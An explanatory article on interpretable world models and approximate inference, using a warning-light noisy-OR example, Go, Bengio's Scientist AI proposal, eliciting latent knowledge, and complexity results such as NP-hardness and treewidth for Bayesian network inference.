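# Interpretable world models with approximate inference and simulation

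## World models, questions and the work of answering them

A world model is a representation of how some part of the world works, from which a person or a program can derive predictions. Newton's laws are one example, and a chart that links diseases to symptoms with probabilities is another. A world model is interpretable if people can read and understand its parts and rules. Even when a model is short and readable, working out what it implies for a particular case usually takes a lot of computation, and can take more than anyone has. Systems built on such a model therefore add a second component that estimates the answers, such as a search, a sampler, a simulator or a trained neural network. This arrangement interests some AI safety researchers because people might still be able to check the world model when the second component is a neural network too large to understand.

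The term "world model" is old and loosely defined. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* (2025) traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head could try out alternatives before acting. AI researchers now tend to use the term more narrowly. *World Models and Predictive Coding for Cognitive and Developmental Robotics* (Taniguchi, Murata and colleagues, 2023) defines a world model as an agent's internal model of how the world's states change, respond to the agent's actions and relate to its sensor readings, and notes that researchers mostly encode such models in deep neural networks. Such a network fits the broad definition, but people can't read it as they would an equation.

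### A machine with three possible faults

Take a machine with one warning light and three possible faults, which occur independently of one another.

| Fault | Probability that the machine has it | Probability that the fault, if present, turns on the light |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.9 |

Nothing else turns on the light. If the machine has several faults, each has a separate chance of turning on the light, so the light stays off only if none of them does.

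Statisticians call this type of model a noisy-OR network because any one cause can produce the effect (the "or"), but none does so with certainty (the "noisy"). *Learning noisy-OR Bayesian Networks with Max-Product Belief Propagation* (Dedieu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes a much larger example, the QMR-DT network for medical diagnosis, in which experts linked 600 diseases to 4,000 findings by the same rule. Unlike the machine here, the paper's general version also has a "leak", a small probability that the effect appears with none of the listed causes.

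A query is a question put to a world model. One query is how likely the light is to go on if A is the only fault, and the table lists the answer as 0.8. If A and B are both present, the light stays off with probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, so it goes on with probability 0.98. Both queries run forward, from causes to effect, which is also how the model's author wrote the model.

A technician in front of a lit machine has the opposite problem. The light is in plain view and the faults are not. They are latent variables, quantities in the model that nobody has observed, and the technician wants to know how probable fault A is given that the light is on. No row of the table holds that number. Someone has to compute it from the model and the evidence, and that computation is inference. (AI companies also use the word for any run of a trained neural network, which is a different and looser sense.)

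The tool for turning a question round is Bayes' rule. For a hypothesis h and observed data d:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d)

P(h) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the data. P(d | h) is the likelihood, the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. P(h | d) is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis given the data. The divisor P(d) is the overall probability of the data, and computing it requires summing likelihood times prior over every hypothesis.

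A low prior can keep a hypothesis improbable even after strong evidence for it. Ghahramani (2015), in *Probabilistic machine learning and artificial intelligence*, works through the diagnosis of a rare disease, with a symptom that appears in 80% of patients who have the disease and 1% of everyone else. The prior probability of the disease is about 1.1 in 100,000, so a patient with the symptom has only about a 9 in 10,000 chance of having the disease. If the patient also tests positive for a genetic marker, the probability rises to 6%. The marker has this effect because it is evidence of an unobserved inherited predisposition, which raises the risk of the disease from one in a million to one in ten.

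The technician's query involves A and the light but not B or C, either of which might also be present. Answering it exactly requires adding up the probabilities over every combination of the unmentioned faults, a step called marginalization. Three faults make eight combinations in all, and the sum gives a posterior of about 0.59 for A. Each further fault doubles the number of combinations.

A question's difficulty depends on which causes it leaves unspecified as well as on its direction. "Will the light go on if only A is present?" specifies the state of every cause. Without the word "only", the question leaves B and C open, and finding the answer, about 0.81, requires a sum. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a question-answering system called Scientist AI, points out that people rarely ask about an effect while listing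 all of its causes. In its example, the probability that rain wets the grass is easy to state, but the probability that it rained, given wet grass, depends on snow, sleet and whether somebody turned on the sprinklers.

Inference can also link faults that are independent in the model. Suppose the technician opens the machine and finds fault B. Because B explains the light, the probability of A falls from 0.59 to about 0.11, hardly above its prior. A and B have no physical connection, and become linked only because either could explain the light, an effect statisticians call explaining away. A technician using a method that assessed each fault separately would miss this effect and look for A as well.

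A simulator is a program that runs a model forward and produces possible outcomes. For this machine, it takes a few lines of code. The program draws a random number to decide whether each fault is present, draws another for each present fault to decide whether it triggers the light, and records what happened. In 100,000 runs, the light should go on about 13,700 times. Simulators run from causes to effects, like the model itself. Ghahramani describes the backward question as the inverse problem of such a program, where the output is known and the task is to find which inputs and random draws could have led to it.

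### Short rules, hard play

The board game Go is a larger example of the gap between having a world model and being able to answer questions with it. Its rules are a complete world model of the game, since a position and a legal move determine the next position. Bengio and colleagues count nine rules and say that they fit on one page of code. The question "What does the board look like after this move?" is therefore easy to answer. "Which move is best?" is extremely hard, because the answer depends on every reply the opponent could make, every answer to that reply, and so on to the end of the game. Each of the board's 361 points can be empty, black or white, which allows about 10^172 arrangements, though not all are legal. Perfect play is computationally infeasible, and play at or above the human level has required comparatively large neural networks, such as those in Google DeepMind's AlphaGo.

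Unlike the machine, Go has no hidden faults and no randomness, so there is nothing to marginalize, and the computation goes into searching through moves and replies. Finding a good move is still inference in the broad sense of computing an answer from a model. The rules of Go are also exactly right, as few descriptions of the world outside games are, so if a program applies them and still plays badly, the problem is in its computation.

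Physics may be more typical of other domains. The equations of quantum physics take few symbols to write, but deriving a molecule's properties from them exactly is intractable, so scientists use simulations that take a lot of computation, or large neural networks. Bengio and colleagues think that a world model generally needs less computation than the machinery for answering questions about it. This is a conjecture supported by good examples, and they say only that it "seems generally true and probably has an explanation".

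### Keeping the description apart from the computation

The idea of building the two parts separately is about as old as AI. In the late 1950s John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, proposed a program with a knowledge base of statements about the world in formal logic and a reasoner to draw conclusions from them. Expert systems in later decades used the same design, with the reasoner called an inference engine. SHRDLU, a program from the late 1960s, could answer questions about blocks on a tabletop. But Quanta Magazine recounts that hand-built models of this sort did not scale to realistic settings, and that by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on world models altogether.

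Probabilistic modelling kept the division and replaced logical statements with probabilities. *Model-based machine learning* (Bishop, 2013) lists separating the model from the inference algorithm among the aims of the approach, because a developer can then change the model and have software regenerate the inference code, and a better inference algorithm benefits many models at once. Its main example is TrueSkill, which had rated players on Microsoft's Xbox Live since 2005 and processed millions of game results a day. TrueSkill assumes that every player has a hidden skill, that a player's performance in one game is that skill plus some noise, and that the higher performance wins. The exact posterior over skills has a complicated shape, so the system replaces it after each game with the closest bell curve. People can question the assumptions about skill without understanding this approximation.

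Separation also makes mistakes easier to trace to their source. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) distinguishes two ways a developer can go wrong with language models, which are specifying the wrong model and specifying the right one but approximating it badly. Model error is a gap between what the world model implies and what is true, while inference error is a gap between the computed answer and the one the model implies. If a loose wire sometimes turns on the warning light, 0.59 is the wrong probability for fault A however carefully the technician does the sum. If the table is right but a hurried approximation returns 0.75, the error is in the inference and the table doesn't need to change.

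Bengio and Hu brought the old division between knowledge and inference into the debate about large neural networks in their 2023 essay *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML*. Yoshua Bengio is a deep learning pioneer at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, and Edward Hu was his doctoral student. They treat reasoning as knowledge plus inference and argue that the world model should be compact while the inference machine should be as large as practical. The world model should hold just enough knowledge to explain the observations, because real data are limited and an oversized model will fit chance patterns in them. A larger inference machine approximates the answers better. It also need not run short of training data, because the world model can generate any number of questions and score how consistent each answer is with the knowledge it contains. Their example is Go, where the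 world model is a few rules and the inference machine is a very large network.

Bengio and Hu were criticizing large language models. Developers train such a model end to end, adjusting a single set of numerical weights until the network predicts text well. The same weights therefore hold both what the network has learned about the world and its procedures for using that knowledge. Bengio and Hu call this an Achilles' heel, because a network powerful enough for good inference can learn a needlessly complicated picture of the world and may then fail on cases unlike its training data. They also predicted that further scaling was unlikely to make language models reliable. That forecast came before OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering and which Bengio and colleagues themselves credited in 2025 with more coherent predictions. The objection to shared weights does not depend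 on the forecast.

Quanta Magazine describes an experiment in which researchers at Harvard and MIT studied a language model that had learned to give nearly perfect directions between any two points in Manhattan. When they blocked 1% of the streets at random, its performance collapsed. A system with a street map and a separate route-finder could delete the blocked streets from the map and run the search again. The experiment shows that a model can give near-perfect answers without a coherent map, but it covers one network with one narrow task, so it is little evidence of how often general-purpose models fail in the same way.

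Bengio and his colleagues call every end-to-end method "model-free" because it learns predictions without forming explicit hypotheses about causes. John Winn, in an online book on model-based machine learning, counts deep learning as model-based because the network's architecture expresses assumptions about the problem and the training algorithm is the inference method. They disagree mostly about what the word "model" means. Winn uses it for any precise set of assumptions, such as that an object looks the same wherever it appears in a picture, whereas Bengio uses it for an account of what causes what, which is the kind of model a technician could look up in a table.

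In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues use the example of science to explain why the readable part cannot produce good predictions alone. Scientists write their theories in language that people understand, and those theories account for a great deal of data, but they mostly do so in combination with simulators or algorithms that carry out or approximate calculations that require a lot of computing. Scientist AI would work the same way, with a neural network doing the calculating. Bengio and colleagues concede that methods with a separate world model have generally done less well when a system must learn that model than in games, where the rules are given, and that nobody had yet tried the inference methods they favour at the scale of the largest AI systems.

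Separating the world model from the part that answers questions does not guarantee that the world model is readable. Bengio and Hu allow theirs to be a neural network that scores how well an answer fits a question, perhaps with some knowledge written in words or formulas, so both parts could still be networks that nobody understands.

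## What makes a world model interpretable

In a system that pairs a world model with approximate inference, a person might be able to understand the world model, the procedure that computes with it, or an individual answer. For the machine with the warning light, all three are easy to understand, and anyone can check the answer for fault A by writing out the eight combinations of faults. The medical network with 600 diseases has a much longer table, but each entry is just as easy to understand and the procedure is the same. A doctor could not check an answer by writing out the combinations, though, because there are 2^600 of them, a number with 181 digits.

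### Three kinds of transparency

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argued that researchers used "interpretable" for several different properties and rarely defined them. He distinguished three kinds of transparency, his term for understanding how a model works. He was writing mainly about programs that learn to predict labels from examples, so his terms need some adapting for world models.

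A model is simulatable if a person can take in the whole model and work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. Lipton noted that this could mean limiting either the size of the model or the computation needed for a prediction. A decision tree, which is a flowchart of questions, can be enormous even though each prediction follows one short path through it. World models are often small but need a lot of computation to produce an answer. The rules of Go, for example, fit on a page, but computing the best move is infeasible. The limit on size therefore applies to the world model, and the limit on computation applies to each answer.

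Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. It applies mainly to the individual parts of the world model, and every row of the fault table meets it. But Lipton warns against relying on it blindly. In a simple model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Someone who reads that weight as the vaccine's effect could get the direction wrong, even though the label is clear.

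For Lipton, algorithmic transparency is a property of the procedure that learns a model. Training a linear model provably converges to a unique solution, even on unseen data, but there is no such guarantee for deep neural networks. Later work, such as *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), applies the term to the procedure that turns an input into an output. Both senses are useful here because a system may learn its world model with one algorithm and answer queries with another.

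An individual answer can also be explained after the fact. For example, a diagnostic program might list similar past patients, which may help a doctor without revealing how the program reached its diagnosis. People explain their own decisions in much the same way, and Lipton notes that human brains have none of the three kinds of transparency.

How readable a model is depends on the reader, and researchers have no standard way to measure it. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) describes a survey that tested people on mathematical formulas. The survey measured simulatability with multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, and decomposability with questions about how the formula behaves as one variable changes. Lipton thinks people would disagree by only a few orders of magnitude about what counts as a "reasonable time" to work through a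 model's calculations, because human capacity is limited. He concludes that no type of model is inherently interpretable, and that a compact neural network could be more transparent than an unwieldy list of rules.

### Hard cases

Even when a world model is as readable as possible and its procedure is fully open, a person may be unable to work out its answer by hand. Rule 30, a well-known cellular automaton, is an example. It updates a row of cells, each on or off. A cell will be on at the next step if exactly one of two conditions holds now: its left neighbour is on, or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour is on. Starting from a single "on" cell, the rule produces a pattern that looks random. A child could apply the rule once, but finding the state of the centre cell after 1,000 steps by working through the rows takes about half a million applications.

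A physicist can read a climate model's equations, but a very large program solves them approximately. Either the equations or the program could be called the world model, but the program produces the forecasts, and reading the equations will not reveal a mistake in its code. The equations are evidence about the program only to the extent that someone has checked that the two match.

The medical network, a causal graph with thousands of nodes, is decomposable but not simulatable. A specialist can check the link between one disease and one symptom without looking at the rest. This is an advantage over a neural network, but it helps most with finding errors in what the graph includes. A reader who checks entries one at a time is less likely to notice that a disease is missing.

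A program that calls a neural network is harder to classify. Suppose a traffic simulator has a line that passes a camera image to a network and stores the result as "probability that the pedestrian crosses". The line is readable, and a reader can tell from the name what the number is supposed to be, but how the number is computed from the image depends on the network's weights. The program is decomposable except for the network, which an engineer can still test as a single component against records of real pedestrians.

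Learned latent world models lack even the names. LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, discuss one approach, the joint-embedding predictive architecture or JEPA, which Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, favours for data such as video. One neural network, the encoder, turns an observation into a list of numbers, and a second network makes its predictions in terms of such lists. Training pushes the encoder to keep as much information as it can while leaving out details that nobody could predict. (Without some safeguard, the encoder can produce the same list for every input, which makes prediction easy and useless.)

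LeCun compares this with the ideal gas law, which predicts a gas's pressure from its temperature and volume without using the positions of its molecules. The comparison shows why leaving out detail helps prediction. But a physicist can say what temperature is and measure it with a thermometer, while nothing in JEPA's training gives a meaning to the seventeenth number in the list. An engineer could reversibly mix the numbers together, adjust the second network to match, and get the same predictions. LeCun accepts that predictive systems learned from data are "not necessarily models that explain anything". He thinks some phenomena, such as the behaviour of a sand pile, may not reduce usefully to a few equations. If he is right, insisting on readable models in those areas would mean accepting worse predictions.

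### Computations that nobody can follow

People can know every rule of a process and still be unable to follow its result. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, called this epistemic opacity. A process is epistemically opaque to someone who does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the steps that matter for justifying the output. It is essentially opaque if human limits mean that person could never know them all. Humphreys thought that most computer simulations are essentially opaque to everyone. He added that some simulations produce large-scale patterns that need new concepts to describe and that scientists can discover only by running the program.

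Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, found the definition of opacity unclear about which elements count. If the elements are large, such as the state of the whole simulated climate at one date, a scientist can inspect them all because there are few. If they are as small as single additions, nobody can inspect them all, but it is doubtful that each one matters. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek avoid this difficulty in *Grounds for trust* (2019) by asking whether a person could survey the justification as a whole. As Beisbart explains it, they compare simulations with the proof of the four-colour theorem, in which a computer had to check a property of more than 1,000 configurations. On this account, a simulation is opaque if nobody can check by hand that the output follows from the model and the starting conditions.

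Opacity in this sense concerns only inference error, since someone who could survey every step of a climate simulation would still not know whether the model is right about the climate. Beisbart's own definition is broader. It says a method is more opaque the harder it is for people to know and understand why its outcomes arise. Under this definition, Rule 30 could be opaque even to someone who had checked every cell, because they could still have no idea why the pattern looks the way it does.

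Durán and Formanek think that scientists can gain knowledge from opaque simulations. Their position, computational reliabilism, is that a result is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not anyone can follow the process. They name four sources of evidence for reliability: checks of the program against its equations and against the world, tests of whether results hold when the assumptions change, the history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. Durán (2025) extends the view to machine learning, where it would justify relying on a neural network that nobody understands.

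Much of ordinary science relies on track records like this, and for a Go program, whose rules will never change, a long record of wins is about the best evidence possible. A track record is weaker evidence when conditions change. Lipton describes a model that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia and assigned patients with asthma a lower risk than others. The prediction was correct because doctors had been treating those patients more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, it would have withdrawn the treatment that made the prediction true. Checking the model's accuracy on past patients would not have revealed the problem, but a doctor who could read "asthma lowers risk" in the model would probably have objected.

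### Do short theories make readable ones?

Scientist AI would write its own world model in the form of theories that explain its data. Bengio and colleagues expect those theories to be mostly readable. Their argument has four premises:

1. The system gives shorter theories a higher prior probability, so between two theories that explain the data equally well it prefers the shorter.
2. A theory made of many small causal mechanisms, each with few variables, is shorter than one in which everything depends on everything else.
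3. Human scientists explain the world with concise causal mechanisms of the same kind.
4. The system writes its theories in a form that people already use, such as mathematics or natural language.

They therefore think people will usually be able to read the theories, but they do not claim the same for the answers. A physicist who knows the causal mechanism that moves water still judges by intuition how a stream will flow, and can't put that judgment into words. Scientist AI's neural network would often reach its answers in a similar way, although users could ask for increasingly detailed explanations.

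The first premise is weaker than it looks when data are plentiful. Under a common version of such a prior, each additional bit of description halves a theory's prior probability. A neural network with a million 16-bit weights takes 16 million bits to write down, so it starts with a huge penalty, but the penalty doesn't grow with the data. If the network gives each observation twice the probability that the best short theory does, it overtakes that theory after about 16 million observations. Bengio and colleagues allow for this, and say that the system could include a specialized neural predictor in a theory as a "last resort" where it finds nothing more compact. They also admit that no search can guarantee finding the best theory. The theories will therefore be readable only if short, accurate ones exist (LeCun doubts this for sand piles) and the system finds them.

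Short theories can also be obscure. Rule 30's name is a compressed description of the rule. A cell and its two neighbours have eight possible patterns, and listing the results in a standard order gives 00011110, which is 30 in binary. The number fully specifies the rule for anyone who knows the decoding convention, but it is much less informative to a reader than the longer version in words. Compression can also join unrelated things. Faults B and C in the warning-light table both turn on the light with probability 0.9, by coincidence. A program that stores the 0.9 once and uses it twice is shorter, but a technician who later corrects the figure for B will also change it for C.

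The argument therefore depends mostly on the fourth premise, the choice of language. *Research Agenda*, a proposal posted online in September 2025, relies on the same premise more openly. It proposes building a standalone world model, with no AI agent attached, that contains enough knowledge to solve problems such as how to align advanced AI. People would study the model roughly as they study a vast codebase or a physics textbook. To build it, they would look for as short a description as possible of a large and varied dataset, written in a language that people can read, such as Python. The proposal predicts that the shortest description will be a hierarchy, because a concept that many details share only has to appear once, at a higher level.

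The best concepts for describing the universe might be alien to people, in which case the compressor might invent its own language. *Research Agenda* argues that the compressor would still have to define this language in Python, and that the shortest definition would be a chain of simple steps that a person could follow from the beginning. A neural network would make a long definition because every weight adds to the length. This correctly counts everything that the one-line call in the traffic simulator depends on, but it does not address the coincidence of the two 0.9s. *Research Agenda* also expects some "code-golfing", which means making code as short as possible, often until it is unreadable, and hopes to reduce it with practical fixes.

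The author cites people as proof that such a model is possible, since they understand their own picture of the world by breaking it into parts. This is less convincing if Lipton is right that people's explanations reveal little about how their brains work. The agenda is also at an early stage, with no working system to test the argument on. The author considers the theory well developed for one of its three subproblems, learning abstractions from low-level data. The second, recognizing a known abstraction in different data, has no formal statement yet, and work has barely started on the third, cutting raw data into suitable samples.

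The smallest world model that makes the right predictions may not be interpretable. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, consider someone who wants to test an AI agent in a simulated world before releasing it. The agent encounters only a statistical relationship between its actions and the outcomes that follow. Many different world models produce the same relationship, so the tester can look for the smallest. Merging states that behave identically shrinks a model without changing its predictions, but sometimes a smaller model exists that merging cannot produce. Its states may need "quasi-probabilities", which add up to 1 but can be negative, such as 1.2 and −0.2. The model still predicts the correct probabilities of outcomes. But nobody can simulate its hidden states, because there is no way to draw a state with probability −0.2, and nobody can say what the number means.

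Rosas and colleagues call this a fundamental trade-off between efficiency and interpretability, but their result is narrower than that suggests. They measure efficiency by the number of states a model keeps in memory, whereas Bengio's argument is about the length of a description, and their proofs assume that the smaller model reproduces every probability exactly. A tester who rules out negative numbers gets a model that can be simulated but has more states. The next section takes up the separate question of how much computation a readable model requires. The result also shows that data cannot be used to choose between a readable model and an opaque one if both make the same predictions, so a designer who wants the readable one has to build that preference in.

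*AI in a vat* also identifies a compromise, the ε-transducer, which treats two histories as the same state whenever they have the same implications for the future. It is the smallest model whose states depend only on the past, and it uses ordinary probabilities. Its states are exactly defined but may not match any human concept. A tester who wants to trace an accident back to its causes needs a different model, one that runs backward in time, and some models cannot run backward without changing the relationship between actions and outcomes.

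### Readable labels with the wrong meaning

Suppose a system learns about the warning-light machine from technicians' written reports, and its world model contains a variable labelled "fault A is present". Training may have tied the variable either to fault A itself or to whether a technician would report fault A. These agree whenever technicians are right, so a system can fit accurate reports perfectly with either one. They differ when technicians are wrong about the fault, which is when a correct answer would be most valuable. The label is the same in both cases, so a person reading the model can't tell from it which one the variable tracks.

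The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and his collaborators called the general problem eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. A trained network may contain information about what is really happening, but it is difficult to extract that information rather than a prediction of what people would say. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, traces the difficulty to how variables get their meaning. In a conventional probabilistic model, a variable gets its meaning from examples of its values that the developers supply, and they have no examples for a cause that nobody can observe.

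Bengio proposes a "truthification pipeline" that would rewrite every training text so that each resulting statement is true. A proven theorem becomes "X is true". A tweet or a claim in a scientific paper becomes "someone wrote X", which is true even if X is false. The system then learns to explain why people write what they write. "X is true" is one possible cause of "someone wrote X", and the author's intentions are another. A user who wants the facts asks about "X is true" rather than "someone wrote X". Because the variables are sentences in natural language, Bengio expects the system to handle sentences about things nobody has observed, much as language models already handle new sentences.

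Bengio claims only a partial solution. He argues that with enough data and computing power, a confident "true" or "false" from the system would be reliable, but the system might answer "unknown" when it could have worked out the truth. He considers that good enough for safety, because a cautious operator can refuse any action that the system does not confidently rate as safe. Future harm is uncertain, so the operator would ask a question about its probability that has a definite answer, such as whether it lies between 0.90 and 0.95.

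The weak point is that little data has the factual label. The system has to learn what "is true" means from cases such as theorems and apply that meaning to claims about people, politics and future harm. In the verified cases, "X is true" and "careful people would certify X" agree, just as fault A and the reports of fault A did. When asked which part of the plan might prove hardest, Bengio said that the meaning of the latent variables might drift. He said he had arguments against this but could not completely rule it out, and he suggested testing whether the variables have the same meanings as they would in an ordinary language model. This test could catch large drift, but it could miss cases in which people are wrong, because ordinary language models learned their meanings from what people write.

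## Why exact answers are usually out of reach, and what an easily computed model gives up

Even if every label in a world model means what it appears to mean and every probability is correct, someone still has to compute the answers. For the machine with one warning light, the technician could write out all eight combinations of faults, but there is a shorter way.

It starts from the chance that the light stays off. Fault A is present with probability 0.10 and then turns on the light with probability 0.8, so overall it turns on the light with probability 0.08 and leaves it off with probability 0.92. For B and C, the chances of leaving it off are 0.955 and 0.982. The light stays off only if all three leave it off, and because they act independently the probabilities multiply:

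P(light on) = 1 − 0.92 × 0.955 × 0.982 ≈ 0.137

If A is definitely present, it leaves the light off with probability 0.2 instead of 0.92. Putting that number into the product and multiplying by A's prior gives the probability that A is present and the light is on:

P(A and light on) = 0.10 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.955 × 0.982) ≈ 0.0812

P(A | light on) ≈ 0.0812 / 0.1372 ≈ 0.592

This is the same answer as the eight-way sum, with less work. The saving is small for three faults, but with n faults the sum covers 2^n joint states, while the product needs only one factor per fault.

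### Every lit light doubles the work

Now give the machine a second light, which A and C each turn on with probability 0.5 and B never does. If both lights are on, a single product no longer works. The technician has to start from 1, subtract the cases where each light is off, and add back the cases where both are off, which the subtraction removed twice:

P(both on) = 1 − P(first off) − P(second off) + P(both off) ≈ 1 − 0.8628 − 0.9405 + 0.8525 ≈ 0.049

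Each probability on the right is again a product with one factor per fault. Repeating the calculation with A present gives a posterior of about 0.83. A third lit light would bring the number of terms to eight, and each additional one would double it. Lights that are off add almost no computation. If the first light is on and the second is off, two terms are enough, as they were for one light, and the probability of A drops to 0.46.

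Heckerman (2013) turned this sum into an algorithm called Quickscore in *A Tractable Inference Algorithm for Diagnosing Multiple Diseases*, a 1989 paper that went online much later. He wrote it for QMR-DT, the medical network with about 600 diseases. A finding in that network is a symptom or test result, and it corresponds to a light. Quickscore's running time grows in proportion to the number of diseases but doubles with each positive finding. On a Macintosh II, it typically handled nine positive findings in under a minute, but only a quarter of the 400 cases in his test library took 15 minutes or less.

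Exact methods like Quickscore could handle roughly 20 positive findings. The difficult diagnostic cases in *Variational Probabilistic Inference and the QMR-DT Network* (Jaakkola and Jordan, 2011; first published in 1999) had a median of 36 and a maximum of 61. Jaakkola and Jordan estimated that Quickscore would need an average of 50 years per case on the computers of the time.

Faster hardware has moved the limit without removing it. At 600 multiplications per term, a processor doing ten trillion multiplications a second would get through a case with 36 findings in about four seconds. A case with 61 would take more than four years. (Because the terms alternate in sign and nearly cancel, the program would also need far more digits than standard computer arithmetic carries.)

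### What the theorems prove

A cleverer algorithm might avoid the doubling, and complexity theorists study whether one could exist. They call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, such as the square or cube. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where an efficient algorithm can check a proposed solution, even if finding one is hard. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would give an efficient algorithm for every problem in NP. Most theorists believe no NP-hard problem has an efficient algorithm, although nobody has proved it.

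Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. A Bayesian network is a graph of variables where each variable has a rule or table giving its probabilities for every state of its direct causes. Both the machine and QMR-DT are examples. Huggins (2013), in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, explains that the result holds because such a network can encode a logic puzzle. Take three fair coins, x, y and z, and a light that is on exactly when the statement "(x or y) and (not x or z)" is true, with heads counting as true. Four of the eight outcomes satisfy the statement, so the light is on with probability 0.5. With hundreds of coins and a long statement, even deciding whether that probability is above zero means deciding whether any outcome makes the statement true, which is a standard NP-hard problem.

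The probability contains more information than that, since multiplying it by the number of outcomes gives the number of solutions. Counting solutions can be hard even when finding one is trivial. Roth proved in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning* (1993, fuller version 1996) that counting is intractable even for statements without any "not". Making every variable true satisfies any such statement.

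Roth's result applies to warning lights. Suppose each fault is independently present with probability one half, and each light is on exactly when at least one of the faults wired to it is present. The probability that all the lights are on is the fraction of fault combinations that satisfy a logical statement without any "not". Kwisthout and de Campos use this connection in *Computational Complexity of Bayesian Networks* to prove hardness for two-layer networks that contain only fair coins and "or" rules. A cleverer algorithm therefore probably could not avoid Heckerman's doubling.

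Cozman and Mauá (2016) note in *The Complexity of Bayesian Networks Specified by Propositional and Relational Languages* that the general problem, when framed as deciding whether a probability is greater than a given threshold, is complete for a class called PP, which means that it is among the hardest problems in that class. A typical NP problem is to decide whether at least one solution exists, whereas a typical PP problem is to decide whether more than half of all the possibilities are solutions.

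Approximating the answer is also hard in the worst case. In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby considered two kinds of approximation. An absolute approximation is within a fixed distance ε of the true probability p, and a relative one lies between p/(1 + ε) and p(1 + ε). They showed that guaranteeing either is NP-hard, except when the absolute ε is one half or more, because then answering 0.5 every time would do. Allowing randomized algorithms that are right only with high probability doesn't make either kind tractable, unless a widely accepted conjecture is false.

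Even an estimate allowed to be off by 0.4 can be hard to get when the evidence is rare or hard to explain. Suppose a light can go on in two ways. In one, a switch is on and a set of coin tosses satisfies some long logical statement. In the other, the switch is off and all of those coins, plus ten extra ones, land heads. The switch is equally likely to be on or off beforehand, and we want the probability that it is on given that the light is on. If the statement has no solution, the answer is 0. If it has even one solution, the first way is at least 1,024 times as probable as the second, so the answer is above 0.999. An estimate within 0.4 of the answer would therefore be enough to tell whether the statement has a solution.

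Without the evidence, we could easily get a rough answer by running a simulator a few thousand times and counting the outcomes. But runs in which the light goes on might be so rare that the simulator would never produce one. *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations* reports that several other relaxations of the problem, which people use in the hope of getting both speed and a guarantee, do not make it efficient to solve in this theoretical sense.

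J. M. Robson proved in 1983 that deciding whether the player to move in Go can force a win takes exponential time in the worst case, under the basic rule against immediate repetition. The proof concerns Go generalized to boards of any size, because complexity classes describe how difficulty grows with size and don't apply to a single fixed board. Unlike the results about Bayesian networks, Robson's result does not depend on an unproved conjecture. The exact complexity is still unknown under the stricter rule that forbids repeating any earlier position.

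### From a short model to an expensive answer

These results support an argument that a short, readable model can still take a great deal of computation to query. A model can describe n yes-or-no variables in a number of lines that grows modestly with n, but the variables have 2^n joint states. A question that leaves most of the variables unspecified depends in principle on all those states. Assuming the standard conjectures, some short models have no shortcut for answering such questions.

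The theorems show only that any efficient algorithm would fail on some networks, which might look nothing like the ones people use. Much of the research on inference has focused on finding the networks where inference is easy.

The difficulty of computing exact answers depends partly on the shape of the graph. A row of 1,000 machines, in which a fault in one can cause a fault in the next, has 2^1000 joint states. But an algorithm can start at one end, sum over the first machine's states, pass a small table of results to the second, and continue down the row. The same method works on any graph that branches without loops. If the graph has loops, the algorithm has to group variables into overlapping clusters that form a tree. Each cluster needs a table that doubles in size with every yes-or-no variable in the cluster.

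Treewidth measures how large the clusters have to be. It is found by connecting any two variables that share a direct effect, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and choosing the clusters so that the largest is as small as possible. The treewidth is the number of variables in that largest cluster minus one. The row of machines has treewidth 1. If treewidth is bounded, the time for exact inference grows linearly with the size of the network. *Parameterized Completeness Results for Bayesian Inference* (2022) traces this result to an algorithm from 1988 and notes that treewidth has remained a determining factor in the exact methods developed since.

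QMR-DT has many loops because each finding has many possible causes and each disease has many effects. Jaakkola and Jordan found that the largest set of mutually connected variables in their cases had a median size of 151.5. Exact inference over a set that size would need a table with about 2^151 entries, which is far too large to compute.

Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag, in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* (2010), showed that low treewidth is also necessary in one sense. If the exponential time hypothesis holds, no algorithm that accepts arbitrary networks of high treewidth can be efficient on all of them. The hypothesis, a stronger conjecture than the usual one, is that a standard logic problem takes exponential time. Some specific networks of high treewidth are still easy. With 600 possible faults and one warning light, the treewidth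 is 600, but one product gives the answer. That product relies on the noisy-OR rule, which an algorithm built for any table of probabilities cannot assume. Cozman and Mauá prove more generally that networks built from "or" alone are easy, whatever their graph looks like, so long as the query mentions only things that are absent.

Models made of very simple parts can also have high treewidth. A 100 by 100 grid of variables has a treewidth of at least 100, even if each variable interacts only with its immediate neighbours. The small causal mechanisms that should make Scientist AI's theories readable therefore keep treewidth low only if they do not form too many loops.

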